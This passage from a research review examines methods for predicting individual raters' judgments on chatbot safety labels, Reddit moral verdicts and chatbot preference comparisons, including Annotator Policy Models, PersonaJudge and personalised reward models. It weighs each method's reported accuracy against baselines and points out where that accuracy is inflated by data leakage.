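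*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) measured this kind of responsiveness on two other datasets, where raters gave scores from 0 to 4. One measure is whether each step up a rater's scale makes an "unsafe" reference label more likely. The other is whether the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones. On AI-generated images, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the first measure when trained experts supplied the reference labels, meaning that a higher score from these groups was a weaker sign that the experts would label an image unsafe. They did about as well as other groups on the second measure.

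The choice of reference changed which groups looked unresponsive. Black raters' groups scored lowest on both measures when Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference, but not when they used the experts. They suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd's collective judgment misses. On the Kumar toxicity data, groups for whom religion is important scored lower on the first measure, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. DICES records only yes, no or unsure, so researchers can't use it to study how people use a longer scale. But every DICES-350 conversation has an expert rating of its degree of harm, so they could estimate $g_a$ for each rater.

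### Annotator Policy Models

Two equally strict raters can object to different things. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple and Harvard try to infer what each rater objects to from that rater's labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Models predict a rater's labels with human-readable rules.

The method first converts each text into a list of the concepts it contains. GPT-4o read BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. A model that measures similarity of meaning then marked about ten of them as present in each text. The concepts record only what a text mentions. The next step deals with whether a mention is harmful, which raters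 can disagree about.

That step learns how each rater uses the concepts. If $z_c(x)$ is 1 when concept $c$ is present and 0 otherwise, one version of the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{1 - P(\text{unsafe})} = b_a + \sum_c w_{a,c}\, z_c(x), \qquad w_{a,c} \ge 0$$

The term $b_a$ acts like the rater's strictness, and the weights $w_{a,c}$ show what the rater objects to. Because no weight can be negative, a concept can make a text look less safe but never safer. The other version learns a list of rules, each requiring one or more concepts, and labels a text unsafe if any rule applies. Oesterling and colleagues chose this one-sided design because it is easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that makes it safe.

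They first tested the models on labels from five language models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Qwen. Any two of these five disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts. The policy models matched 71% to 83% of the five models' labels across two datasets, so the paper's headline figure of over 80% describes the better results. The accuracy figures also don't show how many unsafe texts were missed. The rule-based version found only 47% to 78% of the texts that a given language model had labelled unsafe.

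Two further tests are more encouraging. Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and comparing the copies' policy models correctly revealed this difference. They also edited texts to remove the concepts behind an "unsafe" prediction, then had the original language model label them again. Its labels matched the policy model's on most of the edited texts, which suggests that the rules often identify what drives the labels. But some of the edits only added a disclaimer.

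For DICES-350, the team built new concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot each do, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They learned a set of rules for each of the 123 raters and another for the expert labels, then looked for rules that a rater had and the experts did not. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied safely.
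- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject and did not refuse or correct the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since this could encourage the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. They treat the other two as gaps in the safety policy, which didn't make clear whether deflecting or asking a question is good enough.

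Raters who show the first pattern, judging the user instead of the reply, do so consistently. A model given a rater's ID or a few of their earlier labels can therefore score well by reproducing the rater's misreading. In a simulated panel, this rater would keep marking safe replies to rude users as unsafe.

Labels alone can't prove that such a rater misunderstood, though, because someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with an abusive user would produce much the same labels, and that is a real opinion about the chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why. The rules are a good way to decide which raters to question and what to ask them.

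The team also learned rules from the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the suggestion unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with less education called it safe.

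These examples are plausible but rest on very few conversations. Even 100 concepts give 161,700 possible combinations of three, and some will fit one group's labels on a few conversations by chance. Oesterling and colleagues checked the rules by taking the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and calculating how many were covered only by the first group's rules. This shows that the rules describe the disagreements in the data, but testing them on new conversations would show whether they also predict disagreements.

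Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had called safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's model so that it covers objections from every group. This would protect groups that see a harm others miss, but it can only make the policy stricter, because the model has no rules that count toward rating a text safe. It therefore cannot include objections from a group that finds the majority oversensitive.

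### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Annotation Alignment* (2024), by Movva, Koh and Pierson, is the best-known early test of a language-model judge on DICES. It compared ratings of the 350 conversations by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with those of 112 human raters from ten combinations of race and gender. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median rater.

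GPT-4 therefore predicted the average opinion better than a typical single rater did. This standard is easy to meet, because personal views and mistakes both lower a rater's correlation with the average, and personal views do so even when every label is right for that person. The comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4 can predict any one rater's labels.

Movva and colleagues also concluded that 350 conversations were too few to show whether GPT-4 agrees more with some demographic groups than with others. Correlations varied widely among raters of the same race and gender. GPT-4 also could not predict when one group would find a conversation more unsafe than another group, which a panel of demographic personas would need to do.

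The newest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested nine models on DICES and the two other datasets and averaged the results. Without demographics, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 57.9% on individual labels, slightly below the 58.3% of a three-billion-parameter Llama. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, reached 60.9%, or 61.4% when it reasoned about demographics. Larger models probably don't help much here because the missing information is about the rater and can't be inferred from the text.

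The newer models' estimates of the average opinion are not clearly better than GPT-4's either. Haiku's estimates of the share of people who would object to an item had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the true shares, and the best model's had 0.65. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because the datasets and the type of correlation differ. All of these models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Prompts that include a rater's earlier labels probably have the most room for improvement. Sorensen and colleagues tested such prompts on DICES only with Gemma 2, a small model from 2024.

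## Predicting one person's moral verdicts

DICES raters differ mainly in how strict they are, but strictness is less likely to explain disagreements about whether somebody behaved badly. Items in moral datasets usually describe a situation, and the verdict depends on which facts a reader notices and which values they put first, so two people who condemn others equally often can still take opposite sides in the same quarrel.

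Some moral data also comes with far more of the annotators' own writing than toxicity data does. People who give verdicts on the discussion site Reddit usually explain them, and many have commented on dozens of other conflicts. A model can search those comments for signs of what a person cares about.

### One conflict and two readers

Suppose a woman turns away her brother's family, who have driven three hours to her holiday dinner without asking. Reader M cares most about personal boundaries, and reader N about family duty. A simple model of their verdicts is

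$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{not wrong})} = \sum_v w_{a,v}\, f_v(x)$$

The weight $w_{a,v}$ is how much reader $a$ cares about value $v$. The term $f_v(x)$ is positive if the facts count against the woman by that value's standard, and negative if they count in her favour.

For example, M might weight boundaries at 2.2 and family duty at 0.6, while N weights them at 0.8 and 1.8. The uninvited visit scores −1 on boundaries, and turning relatives away scores +1 on family duty. M's log-odds of calling the woman wrong are −2.2 + 0.6 = −1.6, a probability of 17%. N's are −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0, a probability of 73%.

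| Conflict | Boundaries | Family duty | M says "wrong" | N says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She turns away uninvited relatives | −1 | +1 | 17% | 73% |
| She had already told them not to come | −2 | +1 | 2% | 55% |
| She had invited them and forgotten | 0 | +1 | 65% | 86% |
| A father opens his adult son's letters to check for debts | +1 | −1 | 83% | 27% |

M is more lenient than N about the dinner but harsher about the letters, so a single strictness threshold per person can't explain their verdicts in both cases. The facts matter as much as each person's priorities, since M and N would probably agree if they learned that the woman had invited her brother.

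Readers also assume facts that a story leaves out. If M suspects that the woman did invite her brother and left that out, M will probably condemn her too, without caring any more about family duty than before. M might mention this suspicion when explaining the verdict, but it can't be inferred from the verdict alone.

### Verdicts on Reddit conflicts

Most of the work on individual moral verdicts uses the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". A user describes a conflict they were part of and asks whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with a verdict. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) treated the people who reply as annotators. It kept only those who had given more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people on 21,000 posts. About 71% of the verdicts clear the poster.

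The models take as input a post's title and a representation of the annotator, usually built from that person's comments on other posts. The tests covered randomly chosen verdicts, verdicts on new situations (an instance split) and verdicts by new annotators (an annotator split).

| How the model represents the annotator | Accuracy, random verdicts | Accuracy, new situations | Accuracy, new annotators |
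|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors of their comments | 86.1% | 66.5% | 86.0% |
| Up to 100 tokens of randomly chosen comments, placed before the title | 83.9% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| Which users an authorship model thinks wrote their comments | 85.5% | 68.4% | 85.2% |
| A network linking people who commented on the same posts | 86.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| ID only | 85.1% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| None (always answers "not wrong") | 70% | 71% | 70% |

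The 86% accuracy for new annotators comes mostly from leakage, because the test posts also appear in training with other people's verdicts. The ID-only model reached 84.3% even though it had no useful information about the new annotators, so the annotators' comments added at most about two points.

On new situations, where the model cannot look up other people's verdicts, every version was less accurate than answering "not wrong" every time. Their macro F1 scores were between 52.9 and 56.2, compared with about 41 for that constant answer, so the models identified some of the condemnations. The models read only the titles, which can't have helped because titles leave out most of the facts. When Plepi and colleagues tried the full posts in early experiments, though, accuracy rose slightly and F1 fell.

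These results don't show how much annotator information improves on a text-only baseline, because Plepi and colleagues did not run that baseline on this task. They ran it only on the easier task of inferring a verdict from its accompanying comment. On new situations in that task, annotator information raised accuracy from 83.0% to at most 84.2%.

They also report that personalisation helps most when the people in conflict are close. With averaged comments, F1 was 59.2 for conflicts between strangers or colleagues, 62.1 for friends and other close relationships, and 65.7 for families. But the ID-only model's F1 rose almost as much, from 58.9 for strangers or colleagues to 64.5 for families. Verdicts on family conflicts may be easier to predict for every annotator, and testing this would require a text-only score for each type of conflict.

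### Five relevant comments beat a whole history

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* provides the missing baseline. It used data from the same forum, plus 3.6 million comments that the annotators had left on other posts there. These results are for new situations.

| What the model receives about the annotator | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
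| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All their comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| 5 random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 5 comments most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| 30 comments most similar to the post | 68.8% | 59.2 |
| 5 sentences most similar to the post | 67.4% | 57.4 |

Using a person's whole comment history predicted their verdicts no better than using none of it, although the paper's text reports an improvement. Using five relevant comments raised F1 by 6.6 points. An average over hundreds of comments probably captures a person's tone and favourite topics, while a few comments on similar quarrels show how that person weighs the same considerations. Single sentences worked less well than whole comments, perhaps because they cut off the reasoning.

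An accuracy of 71.4% is still only about what always answering "not wrong" would achieve. The improvement is that the model finds more of the condemnations. Many of the comments begin with the person's verdict on the other post, so this is not evidence that a diary or work emails would be as useful.

An earlier study of 30 very active commenters found a smaller gain. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, sorted situations into 20 topics and kept the six comments per person on each topic that had the most words from a dictionary of moral terms. A model that learned which of these comments to attend to reached an F1 of 61.1, compared with 59.1 for a text-only model. Replacing the comments with random numbers lowered the F1 to 59.2, so the gain came from what people had written and not from the larger model.

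### Matching cases by the values in conflict

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (2025), Lee and Goldwasser match cases by the values in conflict, because a person's comment about one wedding may be little help in predicting how they will judge another. A language model identifies the values that clash in a new situation, and the system retrieves five earlier cases in which the person had to choose between similar values. GPT-4o then predicts the person's verdict.

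The test covered the forum's eight most active commenters, who had each left at least 1,782 verdicts. About 45% of the test cases were controversial, meaning that fewer than 70% of commenters agreed on the verdict. The scores are macro F1.

| Method | All cases | Controversial cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with other people's comments | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o with random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
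| GPT-4o with 5 similar situations and the person's verdicts | 72.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o with the person's comments on 5 similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o with 5 cases matched by values | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the person's own verdicts | 70.5 | 60.0 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 when it was given comments from people other than the one whose verdicts it was predicting. Most verdicts are predictable from common opinion, so the model's own judgment of the situation was often enough to predict them. On controversial cases, it scored little better than guessing.

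Matching by values then raised it by eight points, the best evidence here that a model can learn a person's priorities. But RoBERTa, a small model given only the situation, did almost as well after training on more than a thousand of the person's verdicts. Over the full set of cases, written explanations beat bare verdicts by four points, but they didn't help on the controversial ones. These differences come from only eight people, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

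The retrieved cases also give a rough picture of each person. One commenter put boundaries ahead of social expectations in 90% of the cases where the two clashed, and another did so in 45%, much like M and N. Almost all eight preferred good communication to a competing value about emotional influence, so that preference would not help tell them apart. A language model inferred these values from the comments, and Lee and Goldwasser did not ask the commenters whether the values fit them.

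### Following a stated value

In ValuePrism, the "annotators" are values, rights and duties, and the labels classify actions as moral, immoral or dependent on context. Sorensen and colleagues used the dataset to test whether their decoder's predictions follow a value profile.

For the decision not to get a vaccine, for example, the decoder predicted "immoral" with 94% probability when given a profile that puts the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" with 92% probability when given one that stresses individual liberty. Gemini matched ValuePrism profiles to the resulting predictions correctly 91.7% of the time.

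This shows that a model can follow a stated value, but not that it can predict a person, who holds many values at once. In the holiday dinner example, a ValuePrism "annotator" would give one value a positive weight and all the others zero. M and N both care about boundaries and family but differ in how much weight they give each, so a profile that lists "personal boundaries" and "family duty" would fit both. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of how the decoder handles conflicting values within a profile to future work.

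### Ratings of everyday norms

Social Chemistry, which Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, breaks situations down into short rules of thumb, each of which pairs a judgment with an action. For a post about asking someone at the gym to stop talking, one rule is that it is okay not to want to make new friends at random, and another is that people should be kind to extroverts who try to talk to them.

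A rule contains much less of the story than a Reddit post, so a disagreement about it is more likely to come from values than from different readings of the facts. But two people could accept both gym rules and still disagree about which matters more, and therefore about who was rude. Lee and Goldwasser found in 2022 that most situations came with rules on only one side, so they had to write the opposing ones by reversing judgments. Adding rules to their model's comments raised F1 by only 0.2 points.

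Sarumi and colleagues predicted individual Social Chemistry labels best when they supplemented their user token with a second token based on the content of each person's labels. The second token made little difference on their other datasets, which include hate speech and offensive language. Knowing what a person objects to may help more in predicting their judgments about norms than about offensive posts, though scarce labels could also explain the difference.

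### When the facts are already numbers

Choosing between kidney patients doesn't require interpreting a story. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used data from 132 people who each answered 40 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as age, number of dependents and how much they drank. Given 20 of a person's choices, eight language models predicted the other 20.

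Without demonstrations, the eight language models' accuracy ranged from 54% to 64%, and adding demonstrations lowered it by an average of 0.2 points. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82%, and a decision tree reached 77%, so the choices contained useful information that the language models didn't use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the strongest of the eight, gained 5.8 points from the demonstrations, so newer models may do better.

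Some of the network's 82% must reflect preferences that most people share, such as favouring younger patients. A network trained on everybody's choices would show how much, but the experiment did not include one. Even so, the experiment suggests that, for written conflicts, a language model could extract the relevant facts and values and a small statistical model could learn how much weight each person gives them. Annotator Policy Models already work roughly this way for safety labels.

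### What carries over from toxicity

As with toxicity, knowing how a person judged earlier cases helps predict their moral verdicts, and it helps more than knowing their demographics. The user token improved predictions in both areas. The same leakage also inflates scores on new annotators.

Choosing relevant examples seems to matter more for predicting moral verdicts than sarcasm and irony ratings. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, similar examples predicted those ratings no better than stratified ones. In predicting verdicts on Reddit, five similar comments clearly worked better than five random ones. This makes sense if people apply different priorities to different conflicts, while their habits in using a rating scale show up in almost any sample.

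Several things remain untested in these studies:

- None checks whether a person's toxicity labels help predict their moral verdicts, or the reverse. Sorensen and colleagues used one method on both kinds of data, but the moral "annotators" were values.
- The Reddit studies did not ask anyone to judge the same conflict twice, so the ceiling on accuracy is unknown.
- Reddit users choose which conflicts to comment on and can read other people's verdicts first. Paid annotators usually do neither, and may be easier or harder to predict.
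- The Reddit studies do not test predictions for new people on new situations at the same time.

Predictions may also depend on how a conflict is worded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling conflicts in the third person changed the models' own verdicts 27.3% of the time. At least three of the four models changed their verdicts on a story about a gaming chair from an ex, but the retelling had turned the ex into a "partner", a factual change that might matter. None of these studies tested whether predictions of a particular person's verdict are equally unstable. A simple check would be to predict each verdict from several faithful retellings and discard the prediction if it keeps changing.

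## Simulating individual judges of chatbot preferences

Developers collect preference data by showing a person two chatbot replies to the same message and asking which is better. The person picks one or, if the form allows it, gives a neutral answer. The picks then train a reward model, which scores replies so that developers can train a chatbot to produce ones that score well. A standard reward model turns the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two replies into a probability:

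$$P(\text{reply 1 wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for the person, so everyone's picks train the same scores.

Pooling the picks hides the fact that people use different criteria. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a headache. Reply 1 covers causes, remedies and when to see a doctor, while reply 2 is two sentences long. A simple model of annotator $a$ is

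$$d_a = \sum_c w_{a,c}\,\big(q_c(1) - q_c(2)\big)$$

where $q_c$ is how well a reply does on criterion $c$, and $w_{a,c}$ is how much the annotator cares about it. The annotator picks reply 1 if $d_a$ is above a threshold $\tau_a$, picks reply 2 if it is below $-\tau_a$, and otherwise answers neutral. Reply 1 is ahead by 2 on thoroughness and behind by 2 on brevity.

| Annotator | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on brevity | $d_a$ | Answer if $\tau_a$ is 0.5 |
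|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Reply 1 |
| V | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.4 | Reply 2 |
| W | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Neutral |

Because each reply was picked once, the pooled model gives both the same score. Over many such pairs it would learn that length doesn't matter, even though U and V care a great deal about it. Real annotators differ in this way too. Sorensen and colleagues grouped the raters in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One group's profile included "Appreciates simplicity" and another's included "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers".

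### How PersonaJudge predicts a pick

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) tried to predict the choices of 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. In one task they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the more harmless one. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, making 4,200 judgments in total, and each pair received three judgments.

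The interface logged clicks, scrolling, pauses and mouse movements. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the replies and reached a judgment.

PersonaJudge, the resulting method, puts some of an annotator's earlier judgments in a prompt and makes the prediction in two steps:

1. The model predicts whether the annotator has a preference at all. Half the demonstrations are pairs on which the annotator answered neutral, and half are pairs on which they picked a reply.
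2. If the model predicts a preference, a second prompt asks which way it goes. Half of these demonstrations favour the first reply and half the second.

In the headache example, step 1 predicts whether $d_a$ is large enough to pass the threshold, and step 2 predicts its sign. Two helpfulness annotators almost never answered neutral, so He and colleagues skipped step 1 for them.

He et al. tested four kinds of demonstrations: labels alone, labels with interface logs, labels with spoken reasons, and labels with both. They tried each kind with one, two, four and eight demonstrations on four models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier), for 64 settings in total. They drew the demonstrations from 40 of each annotator's judgments and tested on the other 60.

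### Reasons help and logs hurt

The table gives accuracy over the three possible answers. The rows for the four kinds of demonstration average over all models and counts.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Each annotator's most frequent label | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Same models without demonstrations | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
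| Labels and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Labels, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended setting is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight demonstrations that include reasons. It beat the same model without demonstrations by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the setting was among the best of 64. After correction for the number of settings tested, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant.

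Reasons help more reliably on helpfulness, where adding them significantly improved predictions over labels alone. W's label shows only that W found the two headache replies equal, while a reason such as "the first is more thorough but too long" shows that W considers both thoroughness and length. Leaked answers may explain some of the gains in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, but they do not explain these gains, because the prompts never included the reason for the judgment the model had to predict.

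Adding interface logs to the prompt lowered accuracy, whether or not the prompt also included reasons. The model received the logs as long lists of events with coordinates and times, which make it hard to tell whether a pause means doubt, careful reading or an interruption. Summaries, such as the total time spent on each reply, might work better, according to He and colleagues.

Adding demonstrations helped, up to about four. On harmlessness, average accuracy rose from 44.4% with one demonstration to 50.0% with four, and was 50.3% with eight. The choice of model made little difference.

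### What the model learns about a person

On average across the 64 settings, PersonaJudge did not significantly beat always guessing each annotator's most frequent label. It averaged 1.9 points behind on harmlessness and 4.2 points ahead on helpfulness. The recommended setting was eight or nine points ahead on both tasks, but the reported significance test covers only the average.

He and colleagues put more weight on deviation items, where the annotator's label differs from the majority of the three. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% of these labels correctly on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, slightly more than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. When the annotator agreed with the majority on harmlessness, PersonaJudge still predicted a different label about 48% of the time.

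PersonaJudge's predictions differed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did too. But a model given no information about the annotator could show the same pattern if it made more errors on pairs that people disagree about. Each pair also had only three annotators, so one different vote could have put many of the dissenters in the majority.

A better test is to replace an annotator's own demonstrations with other annotators' judgments of different pairs. When He and colleagues did this, average accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. With eight demonstrations, the gap was about four points on both tasks. A person's own judgments therefore give the model some information about that person.

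These results suggest that PersonaJudge and the most-frequent-label guess rely on different information. In step 1, someone who answered neutral on 30 of 40 pairs gets the same half-and-half mix of demonstrations as someone who answered neutral on ten. The prompt therefore doesn't show how often each person answers neutral, and the model has to learn from which pairs they judged equal and what they said about them. This information recovers a little of the dissent, but on average it predicts a person's labels no better than guessing their most frequent one.

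Combining the two should work better than either alone. If the model outputs probabilities, a standard correction is to multiply the odds of a neutral answer by the annotator's own odds. Suppose the model gives "neutral" a 45% probability after balanced demonstrations, and the annotator usually answers neutral three times out of four, which is odds of 3. Multiplying by 3 raises the model's odds from 0.82 to 2.45, a probability of 71%. He et al. did not test this correction, which would be easy to add.

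### Why neutral answers are hard

Annotators answered neutral on 43.9% of harmlessness pairs and 31.1% of helpfulness pairs. Without demonstrations, none of the four models answered neutral on more than 4%. Demonstrations helped, but PersonaJudge still correctly predicted only 36% of the neutral answers on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness. It predicted a preference for a neutral annotator more often than it predicted the opposite of an annotator's actual preference.

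A neutral answer is ambiguous. The replies may be equally good or equally bad, their strengths may cancel out, or the annotator may be unsure. The answer also depends on the threshold $\tau_a$, which is how large a difference the annotator needs to see before stating a preference. If U's threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, U would answer neutral on the headache pair even though U's criteria had not changed. A model can therefore infer someone's criteria well and still misjudge their threshold.

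Annotators who answered neutral more often were much harder to predict on helpfulness (a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy) but only slightly harder on harmlessness (−0.27). This habit seems fairly stable across tasks. Among the ten people who did both, how often they answered neutral on one task had a correlation of 0.73 with how often they did on the other. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds in a larger one, a developer could estimate each annotator's habit once and reuse it.

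Forcing a choice would remove neutral answers from the data without making people easier to predict. W would have to pick one of the headache replies and would do so almost at random.

### Judges that receive a persona

Earlier work gave the model a description of the annotator but not their previous choices. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four models a PRISM participant's age, sex, race, religion and similar details, then asked which of two replies that person would prefer. GPT-4 did best, predicting 72.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the persona, its accuracy was still 68.5%, so most of its success came from the replies themselves.

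Dong and colleagues also had the models report how certain each prediction was. GPT-4 reported high certainty for 120 of 991 pairs and got 90.8% of them right, compared with 70.3% of the rest. The researchers propose keeping only the high-certainty predictions. But when the persona contained only the participant's religion, GPT-4 still reported high certainty for 92 pairs and got 88.0% of them right. Its certainty was apparently high because one reply was plainly better, and the researchers note that many PRISM pairs differ greatly in quality. Filtering by certainty would therefore tend to discard the pairs that people disagree about.

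A persona can also omit information needed to predict a person's answers. On a US opinion survey, Dong and colleagues gave people the same profiles they gave GPT-4. The majority vote of three people correctly predicted 63.3% of the respondents' answers, and GPT-4 correctly predicted 62.3%. When the models were allowed to call two PRISM replies a tie, they rarely did, much like the judges given no demonstrations in the PersonaJudge experiment.

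Sorensen and colleagues made the test on PRISM harder by pairing each chosen reply with the next highest-rated one. Dong and colleagues excluded pairs with similar ratings, which probably explains most of the difference in accuracy.

| What the trained model received about the person | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% |
| All available background and survey answers | 58.6% |
| Up to 8 earlier picks | 58.0% |
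| Value profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4% |

The margins of error are about two points, so the table can't show which description is best. The data has only about six picks per person, and Sorensen and colleagues needed some of those for testing, which left few to learn from.

### Stronger judges and personalised reward models

Two methods infer personas from a person's earlier picks rather than just listing the picks. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) infers one persona per person and adds it to the judge's prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, infer one for each conversation, because the same person may want short answers while driving and long ones at home. Their model then writes a weighted list of criteria and scores both replies against it.

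They tested both ideas on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. From each dataset, they kept only difficult pairs where personal taste seemed to matter.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, basic prompt | 56.3% | 64.5% |
| o3 with one persona per person | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| o3 with a persona and criteria for each conversation | 63.9% | 69.1% |
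| Reward model trained on pooled picks (8 billion parameters) | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| P-GenRM (8 billion parameters) | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 68.1% | 75.9% |

Criteria tailored to the conversation helped o3 considerably. But a small reward model trained on this population's pooled choices, without any information about the individual, did almost as well on PRISM. It also beat three earlier personalised reward models, which scored between 56.7% and 58.3% there. The pooled model is the text-only baseline here, because an untrained judge is too easy to beat.

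The last row averages 16 scorings based on the person's own preferences and eight based on those of similar users:

$$s = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} s_j^{\text{similar}}$$

Accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7% with data from the eight similar users alone. Such data is useful when added to a person's own picks but is a poor replacement for them.

Even more capable general models often fail to predict personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

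For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants again two years later and had each compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. They then had GPT-4o simulate each participant using their demographics, their description of their values and their statement of how a chatbot should behave.

| How the favourite was predicted | Matched the participant's favourite |
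|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o holds its own conversations, then ranks the chatbots | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reads the participant's conversations, then ranks the chatbots | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

The last row is a rough ceiling, though probably a high one because the two answers came minutes apart. GPT-4o fell far short of it. But its aggregate rankings were nearly perfect, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the simulated and human strengths of the four chatbots. Errors about individuals can cancel out when their preferences are combined into an overall ranking.

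The real participants ranked a chatbot tuned to their own past ratings first 31.8% of the time and one tuned to everybody's ratings first 28.5% of the time. After full conversations, they rated the personalised chatbot only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Both tuned chatbots wrote longer and more flattering replies than the untuned one, and participants favoured such replies, so the pooled data partly reflected a shared preference for length and flattery.

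### What to collect, and how long it takes

In the PersonaJudge study, annotators took just under a minute to make a judgment and another five minutes to explain it. Logging their activity in the interface added no time, but the raw logs should be left out of the prompt.

| What to collect from each annotator | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| 40 judgments, with neutral as an option | 40 minutes |
| Spoken reasons for 12 of them: four neutral and four in each direction | 1 hour |
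| The same 20 pairs again, two or more weeks later | 20 minutes |
| A few sentences on what the person wants from a chatbot | A few minutes |

The 12 explained judgments provide enough demonstrations for both of PersonaJudge's prompts, which use eight each. Explaining all 40 would take more than three hours. The 40 plain judgments show how often the person answers "neutral". The repeated pairs give the accuracy ceiling that He and colleagues say their study lacks.

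The written statement is easy to collect and seems to stay accurate over time. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues on PRISM, adding it raised o3's accuracy from 62.4% to 64.2%, while adding demographics raised it to 63.3%. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, 92% of participants agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences two years after they wrote it. Participants were also much more comfortable with personalisation based on ratings and stated preferences than with methods that infer preferences from other data.

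It is less clear whether reasons are worth an hour of each annotator's time. Eight explained judgments take about as long as 50 plain ones, and He and colleagues never tested more than eight demonstrations. On the Kumar data, Sorensen and colleagues still saw a slight gain in accuracy between 16 and 32 labels. A developer with a limited budget should compare eight explained judgments with 50 plain ones on a handful of annotators before asking everyone for reasons.

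## Which annotators are predicted badly

A model's average score can hide large differences in how well it predicts individual annotators. Lowmanstone and colleagues ran the broadest test of which annotators are predicted worst. They trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, then checked whether the error for each annotator depended on how often that person disagreed with others and how many labels they had given.

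The datasets cover subjects such as hate speech, politeness, humour and moral norms, and all use yes-or-no labels or ratings. The algorithms belong to six families:

- Averages of all the labels, of the text's labels or of the annotator's labels
- A separate output head for each annotator, on five different text encoders
- MASDA, which gives each annotator a small network of their own
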